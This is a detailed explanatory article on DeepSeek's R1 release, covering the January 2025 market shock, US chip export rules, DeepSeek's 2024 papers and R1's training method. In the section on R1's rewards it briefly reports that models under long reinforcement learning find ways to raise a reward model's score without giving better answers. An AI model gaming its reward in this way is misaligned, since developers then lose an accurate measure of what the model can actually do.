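# The DeepSeek-R1 release: how outsiders misread a developer whose work was public

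## What happened in January 2025, and what did outsiders get wrong?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length before answering. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", a reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had introduced in 2024, and it let anyone download R1 for free. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. According to the German broadcaster DW, this was the biggest one-day loss for any company in US history. Some American policymakers spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

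The size of the shock is surprising given how much DeepSeek had already made public. The company had published papers on its methods throughout the previous year, and the model it built R1 from had been free to download since late December. Outsiders could have used this material to anticipate at least part of R1, but many investors and officials clearly had not.

### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. He had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. High-Flyer owned and funded DeepSeek, and also provided chips. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, a Stanford University overview, Liang had begun collecting Nvidia processors by the thousand as early as 2021. Outside investors put no money into DeepSeek until 2026, so in January 2025 the financial press had no funding rounds to write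 about.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. DeepSeek pretrained V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its release announcement (DeepSeek, 2024).

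Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the parameters so that the better answers become more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check whether a result is right or whether code passes its tests. Enough RL of this kind can turn a pretrained model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers a hard question and may go back over a step that fails. DeepSeek listed "large-scale RL in post-training" first among R1's technical highlights, and added that the method had needed very little data labelled by people. Users could also read the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about the preview of R1 that DeepSeek put online in November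 2024, points out that the preview displayed its reasoning steps and o1 did not.

V3 and R1 share a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them at a time, or about 5.5%. On the day of V3's release, SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) described a router that sends each request to the part of the network best equipped for it. This is right in outline, but the router chooses afresh for every token, not once per request. The amount of calculation needed for training grows with the active parameters, so an outsider who estimated it from all 671 billion would have got a figure about eighteen times too high.

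DeepSeek released both models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines. It released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It did not release the training data. Outsiders can use the weights to measure very well what a model does, but they can learn much less about the chips, failed attempts and salaries that went into it.

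Computation is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or about 57 days if the whole cluster ran without a break. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to the famous $5.6 million. This is a final-run cost, which covers only the chip time for the run that produced the released model.

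### From V3 to the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Sources differ on when the chatbot app followed. DeepSeek (2025) announced it on 15 January, but data from the research firm Sensor Tower, used in a Reuters report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, dates its release to 10 January. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, publishing the weights and a technical paper, opening a paid service for programmers, and offering the model in its own chat service under the name DeepThink.

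On 27 January, the app overtook ChatGPT as the top free application in Apple's US store, and technology shares fell the same day. *Nvidia Wipes out Nearly $600 Billion in Market Value* (Li, 2025) reported that Nvidia closed down 16.9%, its worst day since March 2020. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19% and that the US-listed shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15%. ASML, which supplies machines to TSMC, lost nearly 8%. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss.

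Many accounts of that week treat the app and R1 as the same thing. The Reuters report of 27 January described the app as running on V3, a model that had been public for a month. Some of what startled the public was therefore an older model in a new, free app. R1 had also been out for a week before the market moved.

### The chips and the export rules

Developers train large models on graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once. A big run needs thousands of them working together, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Four Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the argument over DeepSeek. The A100 is the oldest, and the H100, H800 and H20 are from the next generation, Hopper. The H100 is the full version. Nvidia made the H800 and H20 for Chinese customers to stay within American export rules.

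The first of those rules was a US government notice to Nvidia that took effect immediately. From 26 August 2022, the company needed a licence to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China, according to its statement quoted in ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to 400 million dollars in sales, Fortune (2022) reported. A general rule followed on 7 October 2022, and Nvidia then announced that the A100 did not comply with it, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Most histories date the controls to October. Nvidia could still apply for a licence, but the Commerce Department's default was to refuse. The department dropped that presumption for some chips only in January 2026, as Financial Express' *Has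 Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains.

Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia redesigned a chip each time Washington changed the limits. The H800 was openly sold for nearly seven months, according to the Institute for Progress, a policy group that argued against such sales. On 17 October 2023 the government announced a wider rule, which Nvidia (2023) told investors covered the H800 and would take effect thirty days after publication. Soon afterwards the government told Nvidia that the rule applied at once, as Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported. Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023, and the chip stayed outside the rules until 9 April 2025, when the government began requiring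 a licence for it (Nvidia, 2025).

The periods in which Nvidia could sell each chip to China without a licence were these:

| Chip | What it is | Open sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | The generation before Hopper | Until 26 August 2022 |
| H100 | The full Hopper chip | Never; Nvidia had not yet launched it when the first rule came |
| H800 | Hopper chip for China, with slower links | Nearly seven months in 2023, ending in October |
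| H20 | Later Hopper chip for China | From its launch, after the October 2023 rule, until 9 April 2025 |

So when R1 came out, American law allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to Chinese companies and barred the other three. The situation has changed several times since. The US government approved H20 sales again in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China.

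These rules restrict exports, but they do not stop a Chinese company from using chips it bought while the sale was legal. CSIS (2025) applied this distinction to DeepSeek, reporting that the company had trained its May 2024 model on A100s stockpiled before the 2022 controls, and R1 on H800s, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. Calling these chips "banned" is accurate about their sale in 2025 but misleading about how DeepSeek may have acquired them. Informed writers also get the dates wrong. Mok puts the restriction on the A100 in late 2023, more than a year too late, perhaps because the 2023 rule named the A100 again. That error would give DeepSeek an extra year to buy A100s legally.

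### Four judgements under one word

Commentators who called DeepSeek a surprise were judging up to four things at once: how capable the model was, what it had cost to train, what resources the company had, and what all this meant for rivals and chip demand. Because the evidence for each is different, each judgement needs a separate test, first against what anyone could have known in January 2025 and then against what came out later. Some outsiders were right about some of the four and wrong about others.

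Capability was the easiest to check, because anyone with enough hardware could run the model and test it with their own questions. Some people had already tested DeepSeek's earlier model, V3. On 25 December 2024, a day before V3's official release, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that a preview had taken second place on a public coding leaderboard, behind only o1. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives the scores as 61.7% for o1, 48.5% for V3 and 45.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. V3 was not a reasoning model, so careful readers could already see that DeepSeek was level with good American chat models and behind OpenAI's best. R1 closed most of the remaining gap. The technology site VentureBeat judged that it "nearly matches" o1 across benchmarks, and Mok noted that o1 Pro, OpenAI's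 costlier version, still gave better responses. Neither assessment supports the line in the newspaper China Daily about a Chinese model "able to surpass the U.S. ChatGPT", though DeepSeek's app had surpassed ChatGPT in a ranking of free downloads.

People confused the price of using R1 with the cost of training it. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for o1, which made o1 about 27 times as expensive. But a seller can set a price far above or below its costs, so R1's price was weak evidence of what it cost to train. The widely quoted $5.6 million was a training cost, but it covered only the final run of V3, not R1, and the V3 paper stated that it left out earlier research and experiments. Gregory Allen of CSIS was among those who read the figure correctly at the time, and he warned that the total could be "much higher". Others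 took it for the total development cost, which would include failed runs, staff and hardware, and concluded that DeepSeek had built a rival to o1 for $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's computing resources were the hardest thing for outsiders to see, because the public release did not include a list of its chips. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek was said to hold a stockpile of A100s and that the company said it had trained R1 on H800s. Both can be true, since a company need not use all its chips in one training run. Outside estimates of its total ran as high as 50,000 chips and remain in dispute. Much of the policy debate was about this unknown. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collected reactions from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank he leads. One of them, Rush Doshi, divided commentators into "downplayers", who suspected a covert supply of advanced chips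 and held that the export controls still worked, and "hypers", who thought the controls had largely failed. As Doshi reports it, the hypers' case does not depend on how many chips DeepSeek had, because the controls failed whether DeepSeek obtained chips in spite of them or found ways to manage without. A full list of DeepSeek's hardware would have shown one side to be wrong about the facts, but it would not have ended the argument over policy.

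No document from DeepSeek could have settled how R1 would affect rivals and chip demand, because that was a forecast. Froman describes investors' fear that if a newcomer with less advanced chips could match Silicon Valley, then Nvidia and the whole American AI industry were overvalued. For Nvidia, this assumes that buyers would respond to cheaper training by buying fewer chips, when they might instead train more models and serve more users. Some market analysts argued at the time that buyers would do the latter, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently often raises total consumption of it. In its next quarter, which ended on 27 April 2025, Nvidia's revenue was 44.1 billion dollars, 69% more than a year before. This supports the analysts' view, but only weakly, because it is a single quarter and customers had probably placed many of those orders before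 R1 appeared.

The sellers had a better case about rivals. Michael Horowitz, another fellow Froman consulted, pointed out that DeepSeek had built on other companies' models, and he thought the advantage of moving first might be limited in this generation of AI. That is a serious problem for a company that sells access to a model but a much smaller one for Nvidia, which sells chips to everybody, yet Nvidia's shares took the largest loss.

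## What had DeepSeek published before R1?

During 2024 DeepSeek published papers on most of the parts that went into R1. They covered the design that made the model cheap to run, the algorithm that trained it and the pretrained model underneath it. DeepSeek did not explain how it had turned that pretrained model into a reasoning model until R1 came out on 20 January 2025. R1 drew on these earlier releases:

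| Date | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM | General models of 7 and 67 billion parameters, with rules for planning training runs |
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE | A mixture-of-experts design with many small experts |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | GRPO, a cheaper method of RL |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | Latent attention, which shrinks the memory a model needs while writing |
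| June 2024 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | The V2 design and GRPO applied to programming |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | A reasoning model, available only as a chat service |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | The 671-billion-parameter model on which DeepSeek built R1 |

This list was chosen with hindsight. DeepSeek also published a paper on a family of code models in January 2024 and released two versions of a model called V2.5 later that year, and a reader at the time could not have known which releases would matter most. *The DeepSeek Series*, Mohanty's (2025) overview of the company's papers, dates V2 to June 2024. CSIS's date of May fits better, because DeepSeek's June paper on Coder V2 describes further training of a partly trained V2.

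### Sparse experts, January 2024

The DeepSeek LLM paper was about planning how to divide a fixed amount of arithmetic between a larger model and more training text. According to Mohanty, it used the relation C = M × D, where C is the total arithmetic of a training run in FLOP, M is the arithmetic per token and D is the number of tokens. Outsiders can use the same relation to estimate a training run's arithmetic if the developer reveals the active parameters and the number of training tokens, even if it reveals nothing about its chips.

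DeepSeek trained both sizes of the model on 2 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and it reported that the larger one beat Meta's LLaMA 2 70B at mathematics and coding. But on MATH, a standard set of school competition problems, the chat version scored 32.6%, far behind the 52.9% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4, so a reader in January 2024 could reasonably have taken DeepSeek for a competent follower.

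DeepSeekMoE, published the same month, was more original. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and it usually does most of the arithmetic. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router that scores every expert for each token and uses only the best few. The output of the layer is then

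output = u + g₁·E₁(u) + g₂·E₂(u) + … + gₙ·Eₙ(u)

where u is the token's current representation, E₁ to Eₙ are the experts, and the weights g come from the router. The router sets nearly all of the weights to zero, and the computer skips every expert whose weight is zero.

Earlier mixture-of-experts models used a few large experts, typically 8 or 16. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that each of these experts had to cover too many unrelated subjects. They split the experts into smaller ones and used more of them at once. With 16 experts and 2 chosen per token, there are 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four, the router can choose 8 from 64, which allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. The 8 quarter-size experts take the same amount of computation as 2 full ones. Dai and colleagues also set aside a few shared experts that process every token, so that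 the others don't each have to learn the same common knowledge.

The best evidence in the DeepSeekMoE paper is a comparison with DeepSeek's own conventional 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter sparse model on the same 2 trillion tokens, and it performed about as well with roughly 40% of the arithmetic. The abstract compares the sparse model with LLaMA 2 7B instead, which is a looser test because Meta used different training data. The paper also describes a preliminary 145-billion-parameter version that matched DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model with 28.5% of the arithmetic.

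Someone who read this paper in January 2024 could have inferred that DeepSeek's next large model would probably be sparse, and that it would cost much less than its total parameter count suggested. Both were true of V2 and V3.

### GRPO, February 2024

A month later, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the algorithm that DeepSeek would use to train R1. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter code model from the family described in January in *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), because they had found that a model trained on code was a better starting point for mathematics than a general one. They then trained it on another 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages selected from a public web crawl. Before any RL, the model scored 36.2% on MATH, ahead of the 33.6% that Google's Minerva had achieved with 77 times as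 many parameters.

In RL, an answer's score alone is not enough to decide whether training should encourage it, because an average answer to an easy question may score higher than an excellent answer to a hard one. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), therefore uses a second model, the value model, to predict how well an answer is likely to score. Training then encourages answers that score higher than predicted. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation.

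Shao and colleagues removed the value model. In their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question many times and each answer competes with the others. The algorithm gives answer i an advantage, calculated from the rewards r₁ to rₙ of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … rₙ) ÷ (standard deviation of r₁ … rₙ)

If a model answers a hard question four times and gets it right once, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has about −0.58. On an easier question with three right answers out of four, the mean is 0.75, so each right answer gets only about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. The algorithm therefore pushes the model strongly towards rare successes and away from rare failures.

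Training then makes tokens more likely if they come from answers with a positive advantage and less likely otherwise. GRPO takes two precautions from PPO. It clips the effect of each update so that one lucky batch cannot change the model too much, and it penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question if the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. *Reasoning Curriculum* (October 2025) avoids this by using a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right answer and one wrong one. The paper also attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success, which suggests that much of the field's interest came after R1.

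Shao and colleagues used 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each. They trained a separate reward model on answers that a rule had already checked, and it gave each answer a graded score instead of the simple right-or-wrong mark in the example above. RL raised the result on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, close to GPT-4. Scores also rose on a Chinese mathematics test, though the RL stage had used no questions from it.

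DeepSeekMath gave a modest explanation for the gain from RL. The researchers drew many answers to each question and measured how often at least one was right and how often the most common answer was right. RL improved only the second measure. It seemed to them that RL had made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve sometimes, without improving its "fundamental capabilities". They suspected that this was partly because they had used a simple method of sampling answers and a narrow set of questions. A careful reader in February 2024 would therefore have learned that DeepSeek had an inexpensive RL method that worked for mathematics, but would also have had reason to expect only limited gains from it.

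### Latent attention and larger models, May and June 2024

DeepSeek trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens. The model had 236 billion parameters but used 21 billion for each token, because of its mixture-of-experts design. It also used a new method called multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text.

A model computes a key and a value for every token it reads or writes. When it produces a new token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys to find the relevant ones, then draws on their values. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own keys and values. The model keeps all of these in memory to avoid recomputing them. This store, the key-value cache, grows with every token, and in a long text it can fill much of a chip's memory.

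Latent attention stores a compressed summary instead. DeepSeek gives the equations in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In simplified form they are

c = D·h, then K = Uₖ·c and V = Uᵥ·c

where h is the token's representation at that layer, c is a much shorter vector (the latent vector), and K and V are the keys and values for all the heads. The matrices D, Uₖ and Uᵥ are part of the trained parameters. The model stores c and rebuilds K and V from it when needed. It also stores one short extra key, shared by all the heads, that records the token's position in the text.

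As a made-up example, a layer with 100 heads, each with a key and a value of 100 numbers, would store 20,000 numbers per token. With a latent vector of 500 numbers and a position key of 100, it would store 600, or 3% as many. Compression can lose information, and DeepSeek based its claim of performance comparable to ordinary attention on its own tests. But once the company released the weights, anyone could check how well the resulting models performed.

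Secondary accounts of this work are not always reliable. Mohanty credits V3 with several improvements to latent attention. He says, for example, that V2 stored keys and values separately and V3 stores them in one shared vector. But his own equations for V2 show a single shared vector, and the V3 report's section on attention describes the method as carried over from V2.

In May 2024 the obvious conclusion was that latent attention had commercial value, since a model that needs less memory can handle longer documents and serve more users on the same chips. It later also made reasoning models cheaper to train, because such a model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and RL requires many answers to every question. A reader would have needed unusual foresight to see this in May, before OpenAI had shown o1.

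The following month, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that these techniques worked together at scale. The team took a V2 model already trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, trained it on another 6 trillion, mostly code, and then applied GRPO, which they described as the same algorithm V2 had used. By June 2024, DeepSeek had publicly reported running GRPO on a sparse model with 236 billion parameters, more than thirty times as many as in the February experiment. The new model scored 75.7% on MATH, just below the 76.6% of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

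One experiment in the paper pointed away from what DeepSeek would do with R1. A computer can score a program by running test cases and giving 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Zhu and colleagues thought this signal too noisy, because some problems had only a few tests and a faulty program might pass. They trained a reward model on the test results and compared the two methods on in-house programming problems. The reward model did clearly better, and they used it from then on. A reader extrapolating from this paper would have expected DeepSeek's next RL effort to rely on trained reward models.

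### The preview and V3, November and December 2024

On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview online, about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. DeepSeek claimed performance at the level of o1-preview on MATH and on AIME, a difficult American school competition in which every answer is a number. It also promised that open models were "coming soon". *Reasoning Revealed* reported DeepSeek's own scores, in which the preview got 52.5% on AIME and 91.6% on MATH, compared with 44.6% and 85.5% for o1-preview. The preview beat o1-preview and four other models on three of the six tests compared.

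DeepSeek also published a chart, the most informative part of the announcement, showing that the preview's AIME score rose steadily as it reasoned for longer. Developers mainly improve the accuracy of ordinary chat models by training larger ones, but users could also improve the preview's accuracy by letting it write more. OpenAI had presented the same property as o1's main advance. The chart indicated that DeepSeek had a working model of the new kind, rather than an old one tuned for a mathematics test.

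Maginative's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Challenges OpenAI with New Reasoning Model* noted that DeepSeek had given no model card, detailed benchmarks or full account of the training. Outsiders could send the model up to 50 messages a day through the chat service, but they could not download it. These gaps in information and access justified some doubt about the exact scores, but much less about whether the model could reason, since anyone could give it a new problem and read its working.

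V3 followed on 26 December, with weights and a long report that included the famous cost figure for the final training run. Technically, V3 was an enlarged V2. It had 2.8 times as many parameters, but only 1.8 times as many were active for each token. DeepSeek also trained it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Pretraining compute is proportional to active parameters times training tokens, so V3's pretraining needed only about 3.2 times as much arithmetic as V2's.

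The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explained several new engineering steps, including a way to spread tokens more evenly among the experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others get little training, and some chips sit idle while others are overloaded. Earlier versions added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. In V3, DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias that affects only whether the router picks it. After every training step, the system slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the more usual 16-bit ones, and overlapped communication between chips with calculation to reduce waiting. The overlap was important on the H800 because its links between chips were slower.

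In the V3 report, DeepSeek described distilling reasoning ability into V3 from a model of the "DeepSeek-R1 series" during the last stages of training. This should have interested anyone who remembered the November preview, because DeepSeek must already have had a working R1 model to do it. However, the version of the report now in general use dates from February 2025, after R1's release, and its wording may differ from the December original.

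DeepSeek also released V3's base model, which had been pretrained but not yet trained to answer questions. This model was the exact starting point for R1, and outsiders had it twenty-five days before R1 appeared.

### What R1 added

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models: R1-Zero, an experiment, and R1, the product. The account below follows the paper's revised text, which is longer than the version released with the model and differs from it in places, so readers in January 2025 did not have every detail.

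For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to V3's base model. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate many worked examples, but DeepSeek skipped this stage because it hypothesized that human examples might limit what the model could discover. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, without specifying how to reason.

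At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. Simple programs scored the answers by checking mathematical results and running tests on code. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. GRPO then compared the 16 answers with one another, using the formula from February 2024. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers.

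Training raised the base model's average score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek drew 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score reached 86.7%. The answers grew steadily longer during training, although length was not rewarded. The model began checking its results, trying other approaches and going back over earlier steps, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often in these passages.

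The algorithm was almost a year old, but DeepSeek had changed nearly everything around it. The table compares the two experiments:

| | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | R1-Zero, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on worked examples | 671 billion parameters, pretraining only |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
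| Who or what marks the answers | A trained reward model | Fixed rules |
| Weight of the penalty for drifting | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The limit on length may be the most important difference. A model that must finish within 1,024 tokens has little room to notice a mistake and start again, so the February experiment could hardly have produced the behaviour that made R1-Zero notable. The much weaker penalty for drifting also let the model move far from its starting point. DeepSeek did not test these changes one at a time in the paper's main experiments, so how much each contributed is uncertain.

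DeepSeek also explained why it had gone back to fixed rules after the opposite finding in June. It had observed that during long RL runs a model tends to find ways to raise its score from a reward model without giving better answers. A rule that compares a number with the correct number is much harder to exploit. DeepSeek's original objection to rules for code was poor test coverage. For one set of 7,655 programming-contest problems, it addressed this by having V2.5 write programs that generated new tests, then keeping the tests that correct solutions passed and faulty ones failed.

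R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in several stages and reported the scores after each. ArenaHard, the last column below, measures how well a model handles ordinary users' requests, with another model as the judge.

| Model | Training stage | AIME 2024 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model, nothing else | 77.9% | 53.6% |
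| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable worked examples | 59.0% | 77.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | RL with fixed rules, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on a mix of reasoning and general answers | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 | A second round of RL, with reward models for general requests | 79.8% | 92.3% |

Training on readable examples at first made the model much worse at mathematics, and RL then recovered the loss. After all the stages, R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. The later stages mostly made the model something people would want to use. The reasoning ability came from RL with fixed rules on a strong base model, and no DeepSeek paper before January 2025 had described that combination.

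### How much of R1 a reader could have foreseen

R1's capability was the easiest part to predict. DeepSeek's scores on MATH rose from 32.6% at the start of 2024 to 51.7% in February, 75.7% in June and 91.6% in November. The February and June scores were about a point below those of the best OpenAI model working without outside tools, and the November score was above o1-preview's. DeepSeek reported all of these scores and comparisons itself, and a single public test is a narrow measure. Even so, anyone who had followed them and tried DeepSeek's preview had good reason by late November to expect an open DeepSeek model near the level of o1-preview fairly soon. The finished R1 went further and matched the full o1. The preview had made such a quick match plausible but had not shown that it would happen.

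The architecture was also predictable. R1 has the same architecture as V3, which combined methods that DeepSeek had published and tested in smaller models. A reader could have worked out from V2 alone that the next model would be sparse, use latent attention and cost much less to run than its size implied.

The training method was much harder to foresee, and parts of the record were misleading. DeepSeekMath expressed doubt that RL had added new abilities, and Coder V2 described trained reward models as preferable to plain rules. Both papers applied RL only after supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero departed from all of this. A reader who relied on these papers would have made a worse prediction than someone who ignored them and tried the preview.

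R1 used GRPO, which had been public for eleven months, but DeepSeek's own later tests weaken the case that it was the main clue outsiders missed. When a smaller model was tested on MATH, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but careful tuning brought PPO close to GRPO's level. Although GRPO made training simpler and less resource-intensive, it was not the only possible route. DeepSeek itself named hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power for RL as the keys to R1's reasoning. Its 2024 papers gave outsiders good evidence that it had the first two for mathematics and code, but much less evidence about its computing power.

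### Chips and author lists

Outsiders could also have learned about DeepSeek's hardware without understanding its methods. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's owner, reportedly bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021, before the export controls. In January 2024 Dai and colleagues wrote that they had run their experiments on clusters of A100s and H800s. From these facts, a reader could have concluded that DeepSeek had access to two generations of Nvidia chips, possibly including thousands of the older A100s. They could not have worked out how many H800s it had, because the paper did not give the number of chips in either cluster.

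The papers also named the people who did the work. DeepSeekMath had eleven authors, three of whom were interns when they led the project. All three were also on the Coder V2 paper four months later, which listed about forty people, including Liang Wenfeng. The R1 paper lists eighteen core contributors, at least eight of whom had co-written DeepSeekMath. The contribution notes in its current version credit Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics, and credit Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo equally with creating R1-Zero. Song, Wang and Guo had all co-written DeepSeekMath.

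During 2024, an outsider could have learned from the author lists of DeepSeek's papers that the people who developed its RL methods had stayed with the company and moved on to its largest models. That was useful evidence of continuity, though it couldn't show how well the next model would work. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, later led a study that used these lists to trace more than 200 DeepSeek researchers. Most of the names the study needed were public before R1, and an analyst could have begun the same work in the summer of 2024.

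## Who was watching DeepSeek, and what did they expect?

Specialists had been writing about DeepSeek for more than eight months before R1, and several had praised its engineering, but they said much less about what the company would build next. Even Ben Thompson, one of the best-informed commentators on the technology business, misjudged the public reaction after R1 was out.

### Praise for V2 in mid-2024

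Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that people who knew Liang in 2021 saw his purchases of thousands of Nvidia chips as a quirky hobby. Specialists began to take DeepSeek seriously when it released V2 on 6 May 2024. The next day Patel and Nishball (2024), in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, an article for paying subscribers of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called the V2 paper "probably the best one this year" for the information it shared. They noted that V2 was not far behind GPT-4 despite needing a twentieth of the arithmetic, and concluded that Chinese companies were "now competitive".

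SemiAnalysis also checked whether DeepSeek could be making money at its very low prices. DeepSeek claimed that a server with eight H800 chips could generate more than 50,000 tokens a second, or 180 million an hour. At DeepSeek's prices, that would earn about $50 an hour, while such a server cost about $15 an hour in China. No server runs at full load constantly, so the real margin was smaller, but the calculation left plenty of room for a profit. This is consistent with Liang's statement in July that the price was slightly above cost.

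In the article, Patel and Nishball argued that cheap rivals and Microsoft's own ambitions threatened OpenAI. They then said they had been playing devil's advocate and did not believe it, so the article's title was not a forecast. A similar argument about cheap rivals frightened investors the following January.

Liang made his remark in an interview with a Chinese business publication. The newsletter ChinaTalk later translated the interview in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. The interviewers had collected American reactions to V2. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, had applied the paper's training setup to his own models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected Chinese models to become as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars.

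The general press had noticed DeepSeek too. The encyclopaedia article *High Flyer* lists a Financial Times piece by Ryan McMorrow from 9 June 2024, titled "The Chinese quant fund-turned-AI pioneer". In a column that the Taipei Times (2024) reprinted on 2 July, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote that DeepSeek's Coder V2 had impressed much of the global tech community. She mentioned the model as an aside, after a passage on the Chinese company Huawei and its chips, so someone reading for news of Chinese AI could easily have remembered only Huawei.

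Some programmers knew DeepSeek from daily use. One Reddit user wrote in June 2024 that they had been using its models almost since they came out and rated them among the best open ones for coding. Another enthusiast, prompted by the Coder release, posted a long essay, *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), on the discussion site The Motte. The essay called code generation and "general verifiable reasoning" the most important parts of open-source AI, and these were the areas where R1 later did best.

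### What people made of the preview and V3

ChinaTalk published its translation after DeepSeek had put R1-Lite-Preview online in November, and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". It also said the company's "latest R1 model" had beaten o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. This was an overstatement, since the preview had beaten o1-preview, not o1, and only on some tests. On 31 December, three weeks before R1 came out, ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) repeated the claim that R1 had beaten o1, without mentioning benchmarks. Readers who rightly doubted the claim may also have dismissed the sound evidence behind it.

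When V3 appeared in December, most of the excitement was about its cost. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, posted that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget", as Maginative reported. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* suggested that V3 might change the equation for training costs. Willison quoted DeepSeek's disclosure that it had distilled reasoning ability from its R1 models into V3, then called the cost "by far the most interesting detail". His quotation also shows that the disclosure was already in the December version of the V3 report, which is not clear from the later revision alone.

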